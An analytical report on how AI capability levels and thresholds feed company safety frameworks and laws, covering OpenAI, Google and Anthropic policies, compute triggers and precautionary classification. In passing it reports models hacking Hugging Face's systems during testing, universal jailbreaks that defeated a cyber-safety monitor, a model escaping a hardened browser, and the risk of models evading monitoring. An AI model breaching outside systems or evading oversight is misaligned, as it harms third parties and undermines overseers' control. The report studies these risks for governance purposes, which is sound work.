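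The study also compared AI with no AI, not one level with another. Testing the levels would require another group using an older model from a lower level, and many more participants. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group, even if it tested only for an increase.

The results also apply to models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and a determined attacker might practise more. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials or combine all the steps into one project, so real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not.

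Researchers could instead look for cheaper tests that predict laboratory results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift on many dangerous tasks and on an easy substitute for each, then checking how closely the two agree. It recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25. This is low, since such a correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation, and a substitute could meet it and still be a poor guide to any particular task.

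### Levels of automation in AI research

The main worry in AI research is that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. Anthropic tracks this with Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without anyone involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

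Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To reach these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. If the models share a tendency to overrate AI's contribution, this procedure would not reveal it.

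The figures describe how people and AI divide the work, so they are closer to autonomy levels than to measures of ability. Managers could raise the share of work that Claude leads by delegating more, without any improvement in the model, or hold that share down while the model improved.

A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent may have only a modest effect on speed. If AI took over 26 percent of the working time on a project and finished that part instantly, while everything else took as long as before, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time. It could do that without leading more of the work, for example by making people much faster at the tasks on which they collaborate with it.

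Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the pace of progress directly. A company crosses their proposed threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three months at five times the past pace would add a year's worth of progress beyond the trend, as much as doubling the pace for a year.

They tried the test on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, which they calculated from two older Claude models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the threshold of five. The pace had more than doubled, but over less than five months, and the calculation cannot show whether AI, extra computing power or something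 else caused the increase.

The automation levels seem to be a poor predictor of the pace of progress. The faster progress occurred between November 2025 and April 2026, and in February 2026 Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research work. If AI contributed to the acceleration, it must have done so mostly at the lower levels, where people still directed the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly criticises a February risk report from Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A policy intended to catch such an acceleration could miss it if the policy took effect only at AL5.

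One such comparison is not conclusive, because two older models are too few to establish a trend and the new research tools may take months to affect the next model. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that most of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

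### When models act without being told to attack

The harm model for cyberattacks begins with a person who decides to attack. In 2026, AI models also accessed outside systems while companies were testing them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

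A model needs considerable ability to break into another company's systems, so capability levels matter here. But the model must also make the attempt, and the barriers around the test must fail. If a model tries to reach outside systems in one of every 10,000 test runs, and one attempt in ten gets through, a million runs will produce about ten breaches. Barriers that stop 99 of every 100 attempts would reduce this to about one. An equally capable model that tried ten times as often would cause about 100 breaches with the original barriers.

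*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a way to measure a model's tendencies separately from its abilities. It covers both harmful behaviour and how easily people can steer a model toward it. A regulator would need that information, along with evidence about containment, to interpret a high capability level.

A fair test of whether a higher level predicts more incidents would give models from several levels the same tasks and the same restrictions. Counting incidents by level would not be enough, because developers probably give their most capable models the hardest security tests and the most tools, so those models have more opportunities to cause incidents.

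Anthropic already collects data that could support such a comparison. An automated monitor checks its research agents' actions before they take effect. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Anthropic could check whether the monitor blocks a larger share of actions in work that Claude leads than in work where it only collaborates. A blocked action is not the same as harm, and the monitor will miss some dangerous actions and stop some harmless ones. Even so, the comparison would show whether the automation levels predict anything the company's safety staff need to worry about.

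### From levels to jobs

In labour policy, the OECD presents its level-based exposure measure, published in May 2026, as a way to assess how AI may affect work, skills and education over the next five to ten years. An occupation counts as more exposed when the gaps between AI's levels and the levels it requires are smaller.

Wealth Professional reports that the index covers roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative support scores 0.8, and some jobs within it, such as billing clerk and data entry keyer, score at or near zero. Legal occupations and teaching both score 5.8. If AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, finance and parts of management.

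The OECD appears to add the gaps across the nine scales and average the totals within each group of occupations. The reported value of 5.8 is too large to be an average of the nine gaps, because AI is at level 2 or 3 on every scale and the top level is 5, so no gap can exceed 3. Digital Watch also refers to a "total gap index". If the OECD does add the gaps, it is doing arithmetic on ordinal levels, and the ranking of occupations can depend on how it numbers them. For example, a job that needs level 3 on three scales where AI is at level 2 has a total gap of 3, and a job that needs level 5 on one scale where AI is at level 3 has a total gap of 2. The second job looks more exposed because its total is smaller. If the top level were numbered 7 instead of 5, the second job's total would be 4 and the first job would look more exposed.

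The numbering cannot change the total for a job with no gaps, so it matters most for jobs in the middle, where the total may come from several small gaps or one large one.

The OECD says that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict automation or job losses. In an earlier, more ambitious plan for the indicators, the OECD expected that the easiest jobs to identify would be those in which AI had all the required capabilities, "allowing full automation".

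High exposure may not harm workers. The economist Jeffrey Roach, cited in Wealth Professional, says US diagnostic imaging centres have been hiring even though AI does more of the analysis, because cheaper services have attracted more patients. Demand for bookkeeping, by contrast, has fallen. AI can do tasks in both kinds of work, but the effect on jobs also depends on whether customers want more of the service when its price drops.

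The exposure index can be tested properly, unlike a forecast of biological attacks, because governments regularly record employment and pay. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021) did something similar. It took an older measure of how far occupations relied on abilities in which AI had progressed, extended it to 23 countries and compared it with labour force surveys. Researchers could keep the 2026 index unchanged, follow the same occupations for several years, and see whether the index predicts changes in employment, wages or required skills.

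Labour ministries should also compare the gap in levels with measures that do not use levels. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) builds an index from the tasks people do and criticises most existing indices for treating everyone in an occupation as if they did the same work. One accountant may spend the day entering invoices and another advising clients, but an occupation-wide level gives them the same exposure. If the task-based index forecast changes in their work more accurately than the gap in levels did, ministries would have little reason to use the gap.

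## How levels become thresholds in company policy and law

A capability threshold turns a level into a rule that certain safeguards must be in place if a model reaches a described ability. In the strictest version, assessors can measure both the ability and the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing an indicator of risk with an indicator of control. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach one too, and if it can't, the company should pause. For example, a company might promise that once a model completes a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, its filters must stop 99.9 percent of harmful requests in testing. Anyone with both numbers could tell whether the company had kept its promise. OpenAI and Google, however, describe both the abilities and the safeguards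 mostly in words.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

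In biology, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or carries out the whole process itself through connected equipment. In self-improvement, a High model has the same effect, measured against a 2024 baseline, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

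A High model needs security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, and it committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it specified them.

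OpenAI uses automated tests as the first step in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. For each test, the company chooses in advance a score that would suggest it has. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The group considers all the evidence together, including how sound the tests were. After reviewing the safeguards, it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under a board committee's oversight.

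OpenAI dropped the framework's two lower levels, Low and Medium, from this version because they had played no operational role. A scale needs lower levels to describe progress, but not to trigger safeguards if the safeguards don't change at those levels.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest full text of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, organises protections by the stage of a model's life rather than by capability level. Researchers contain the model in isolated environments, the company tests its alignment and monitors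 it closely during internal use, and further safeguards protect against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Google's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. It is built around critical capability levels, each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model without added safeguards would need to cause severe harm by a route Google has identified. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research. The first three areas have one critical level each, called "level 1".

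Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another covers models that might evade human oversight, but none covers cyberattacks.

Google tests models at intervals, so a model could cross a critical level between two tests. To prevent this, Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. For example, if a critical level corresponded to a score of 80 and models gained up to 10 points between tests, an alert at 70 would give enough warning. If models improved twice as fast, the alert would have to be at 60. Google says it may test more often or move the alerts if progress speeds up. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the test was too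 easy, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether it was.

Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

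Both companies also consider their competitors' safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google may treat weak safeguards on a similar public model as a reason to think its own release would add little risk.

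This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies reason this way in turn, each can correctly say that it added little risk while safeguards weaken across the industry.

### Anthropic's safety levels and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy was the closest of the three to a staged scale. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic called these safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible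 Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

The name caused some confusion because an ASL describes the protections around a model, not the model's ability. A company can apply a high level of protection to a model that turns out not to need it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main parts of version 3.0 are recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for the company's own work, and regular Risk Reports. The ASLs appear only in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and keeps this structure.

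Capability thresholds remain part of the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But much of the report consists of arguments about risk. In the section on misalignment, for instance, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reader has to assess a chain of claims about what models can do, what they tend to do and how well monitoring works, which is harder than checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, such an argument can account for tendencies and safeguards that a capability level leaves out.

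The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are tied to dates instead of model abilities. One goal from February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. A deadline is easier to check than a described ability, but it stays the same even if models become dangerous sooner than expected.

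In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. But the company has since strengthened outside scrutiny. It says that version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in the company's governance, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than before but have less assurance that the company will stop because of them.

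### The three policies on cyber risk

The three companies' policies differ most clearly on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the companies' thresholds, using version 3.0 of both Google's and Anthropic's policies. Google did not change its cyber threshold in version 3.1.

| Policy and level | What the threshold says | Ability or outcome? | Does it state a comparison without AI? |
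|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Ability | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability | No |
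| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Outcome | Yes, with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold; version 2.2 described a dangerous ability but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear | None | None |

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. For example, a model might be able to automate attacks on company networks but add little harm because defenders use it to fix the same weaknesses first. Conversely, a model that only makes fraudulent emails more convincing might add enormous harm if many criminals used it, without automating any attacks on well-defended targets.

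*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects to its requirement of automation, because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it replaces them. However, the threshold refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, so a lenient reader could rate a model High if it only speeds up skilled people. Two assessors might therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about its level.

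Assessors would need to estimate expected harm to apply Google's threshold strictly, and such estimates are very uncertain for cyberattacks. In practice, Google also uses tests of ability to judge how close a model is to its threshold.

OpenAI makes a comparison without AI at an earlier step, when it decides which areas to track. It tracks an area only if the severe harm would not be possible without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. Of the biology and cyber thresholds, only the biology one repeats the comparison with 2021.

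How much a new model appears to increase risk can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that novices had a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task in 2021, have a 4 percent chance with the AI models already available, and would have a 5 percent chance with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but only 1.25 times as likely as it is with today's models. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the 2021 baseline, while its rule about competitors depends on something closer to a comparison with today's models. The company could therefore judge a model to be High and then reduce the safeguards it requires because similar models are already available.

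### Staged scales and separate tripwires

OpenAI and Google mostly use separate thresholds, one or two in each area, and give a model no overall level. This avoids a common objection to staged scales, that a system with uneven capabilities has no single proper level, because a model can be rated High in biology and below High in cybersecurity.

The objection also applies within each area, because OpenAI's Critical is meant to be worse than High. In cybersecurity, the levels are nearly cumulative. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help can almost certainly automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities, which is enough for High. The order is less secure in biology, because High is about helping novices with known threats, while one way to reach Critical is to help experts with new ones. A model trained on protein design might greatly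 help a specialist but be useless to a novice who cannot understand its output. If OpenAI tested for Critical only after a model had reached High, it could miss such a model.

Google's levels for AI research are not cumulative either. A model reaches the "acceleration" level only once developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. It reaches the "automation" level if it could, at a similar cost, fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities. A newly trained model might be able to do this before anyone has used it, and so reach the automation level first. Google recommends stronger security for automation than for acceleration, so a company that applied the levels in order might start with too little protection.

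The required protections can be cumulative even if the abilities are not. Google's highest recommended security level may include the lower levels' measures plus additional isolation of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A company can build its protections in a fixed order, but it should test for each threshold separately.

Tripwires miss dangers in areas nobody has chosen to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies cover it, while Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation. Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. OpenAI notes that a model with High cyber ability and the ability to work alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, and so undermine its control of every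 other risk. It therefore requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked area.

### Compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers need a rule that lets developers know in advance whether a law covers them, and a training compute threshold provides one. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

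A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 120 billion parameters, it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold.

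An auditor can make a second estimate from the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The auditor can compare this figure with the developer's records without testing the model.

But these calculations do not measure ability. The 120-billion-parameter model would be above the threshold even if its training data were useless. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, passing on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. OpenAI's framework covers such models if their abilities increase unexpectedly, but a rule based only on the small model's own training compute would miss them. A model's abilities may even change after training, as GPT-6 Astra's results with two different harnesses show.

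A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability each year. If the ability first appears at 10²⁵ operations, three years later it will need only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and developers could reach it well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover their models, but it would also cover many models without the ability.

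The EU uses compute to determine which developers must write a safety framework, but the framework itself relies on descriptions of ability. Developers can demonstrate compliance with the law by signing a code of practice, under which they give the framework to the EU's AI Office. The code asks them to define their own measurable, capability-based tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

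### How California and New York define catastrophe

California's SB 53 also uses compute to decide which developers it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could result. Anterola and colleagues report that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define it as a risk that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

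These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's framework. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage could count as a catastrophe under the state laws, but it would fall well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI calls severe. OpenAI says it set a high bar to focus on the worst risks and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Even so, a model rated below High could still pose a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

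The legal definition specifies how large a disaster must be, but not how to recognise a model that might cause one. A regulator can count deaths after an attack, but beforehand somebody has to judge how likely the attack is and whether the model's contribution would be "material". Those judgements require the same uncertain evidence as the company thresholds.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though they add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a precise one.

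Companies can also write a separate document to comply with the law. Calvin also objects that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If that is right, the Responsible Scaling Policy is not a reliable guide to what Anthropic could be fined for.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for stricter rules, with mandatory independent testing and regulators who can block releases, internal use and training. Such a regulator would need to decide for itself what risk is unacceptable, rather than simply hold each company to that company's own definition.

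### How the frameworks scored

The frameworks of twelve companies share a form but differ in their commitments. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR in which nine of the frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

Stelling and colleagues scored the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

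Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks outside their chosen categories. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A vague threshold leaves the decision to whoever interprets it, and in most of these companies no independent person had a documented role in checking that interpretation.

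Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A careful company with a short document could therefore score badly. The totals combine many subjective grades, so a gap of a few points means little, although the gap between 18 and 54 percent is probably too large for subjective grading to explain. The review appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's version 3.1, so its scores do not describe either company's current policy.

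### The case for thresholds in words

Companies have good reasons to avoid purely numerical thresholds. A number depends on a particular test, and tests become outdated as models improve, much as the old US export limit for high-performance computers did. A threshold described in words, such as "helps a novice create a known biological threat", can keep its meaning after every current biology test has become too easy.

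Numerical thresholds can also give false reassurance. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or instructions. If the threshold is 60 percent and a model scores 58, a strict numerical rule would let it through, but an assessor would hold it back if they knew that better software had recently added ten points to similar models' scores.

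Google also says it leaves the safeguards unspecified because it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the capability level. A list of required filters written in 2023 might not have covered the dangers of agents that use tools for hours. The drawback is that outsiders cannot assess the safeguards until the dangerous model already exists, when the company has the strongest commercial reason to find them sufficient.

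These arguments support using judgement, but they don't justify keeping secret the test scores that prompt it. OpenAI already chooses such scores before testing. If it published them in advance, its leaders could still overrule a misleading result, but they would have to do so publicly and give their reasons.

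## What happens when a threshold is applied without a measurement

Available tests cannot always settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under precautionary classification, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold because tests could not rule it out. OpenAI did this for biology in July 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026. In August 2026 it faced the same uncertainty about whether a model had reached Critical, its highest level.

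### ChatGPT agent and biology

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI treated the model as High, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, says the company did so without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold.

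The test results were mixed. The model corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than its predecessors but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that its errors could set back even semi-experienced users by months.

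OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small gains. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and this one was slightly better. A company that compares each release only with the last one could cross a threshold through a series of small gains without seeing a large jump.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. It also checked all of the model's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a second model judged whether the answer was safe to show. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* calls these safeguards "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI's case for the system's safety now relied on them and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. If the filters failed, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

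The precaution soon became the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats it in nearly the same words, and the company was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026. Once the safeguards exist, a company has little reason to pay for a large laboratory trial that might show they are unnecessary. Readers also can no longer use the label to distinguish these models, since all of them have it.

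### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in cybersecurity are more structured. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a benchmark and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

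On professional hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. The clearest improvement was in simulated network attacks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so these results don't measure how reliably the model succeeds.

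OpenAI describes passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. The security company Irregular also tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI concluded that it could not be certain the model had High abilities, but could not rule them out.

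OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked risky behaviour by account. Users who often needed the riskier functions had to verify their identity. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reports that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

Testers tried to defeat these safeguards with universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many different requests. They spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six that worked on every test prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided it could still launch, because the monitor was only one layer of protection and the company could detect and ban users who got past it.

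OpenAI was less cautious about a second danger, that GPT-5.3-Codex itself might evade control. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for any internal use of a model with High cyber ability. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

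The two decisions are hard to reconcile. OpenAI acted on cyber ability because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not act on long-range autonomy because it had not found evidence of a crossing, though some of its own findings pointed toward one. The system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

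The watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and so violating California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Calvin replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

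### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's position on Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. At that point, it had only a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, the company said Astra met it.

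OpenAI began applying safeguards to Astra before the evidence was complete. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But the framework had not specified the safeguards for Critical, so OpenAI had to choose them when it already had a model that might need them.

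The later evidence was much stronger. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

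Even this designation involved judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts had to infer that success on these systems would carry over to others, which is reasonable for a model that can find new flaws by itself.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical threshold therefore determined how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release.

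### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic has also acted on uncertain evidence about biology. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the company did not consider this a major new risk but still applied its ASL-3 protections against universal jailbreaks and model theft.

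Anthropic later separated two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If the model has not actually reached CB-1, Anthropic has added unnecessary protections, but if it has reached CB-2, the model may lack protections it needs.

### What a negative result is worth

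An invented example shows why a negative test result may not be enough to justify standing down. Suppose that needless safeguards cost 1 and a missed crossing costs 20. If the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is *p*, the expected costs are:

- with safeguards: 1 − *p*
- without safeguards: 20*p*

Applying safeguards has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. This simple version assumes that safeguards work perfectly and counts the loss from applying them only when they turn out to be unnecessary.

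Now suppose that assessors initially give a model a 20 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, and that their test catches 70 percent of crossings and clears 95 percent of models that have not crossed. Among 1,000 such models, the test misses 60 of the 200 that have crossed and clears 760 of the 800 that have not. A negative result therefore leaves a 60 in 820 chance, or about 7.3 percent, that the model has crossed. This is still above 4.8 percent, so the company should keep the safeguards.

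A positive result would raise the probability to about 78 percent, so the company should add safeguards whatever the test shows, and it could make that decision without running the test.

Better elicitation, such as giving the model better tools and instructions, can make the test useful. If the test then catches 90 percent of crossings, it misses 20 of the 200. After a negative result, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 20 in 780, or about 2.6 percent, and the company can stand down. A negative result justifies standing down only if the test catches more than 81 percent of crossings.

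The expected costs show how much the improvement is worth:

| Policy | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | 4.00 |
| Add safeguards only if the 70 percent test is positive | 1.24 |
| Always add safeguards | 0.80 |
| Add safeguards only if the 90 percent test is positive | 0.44 |

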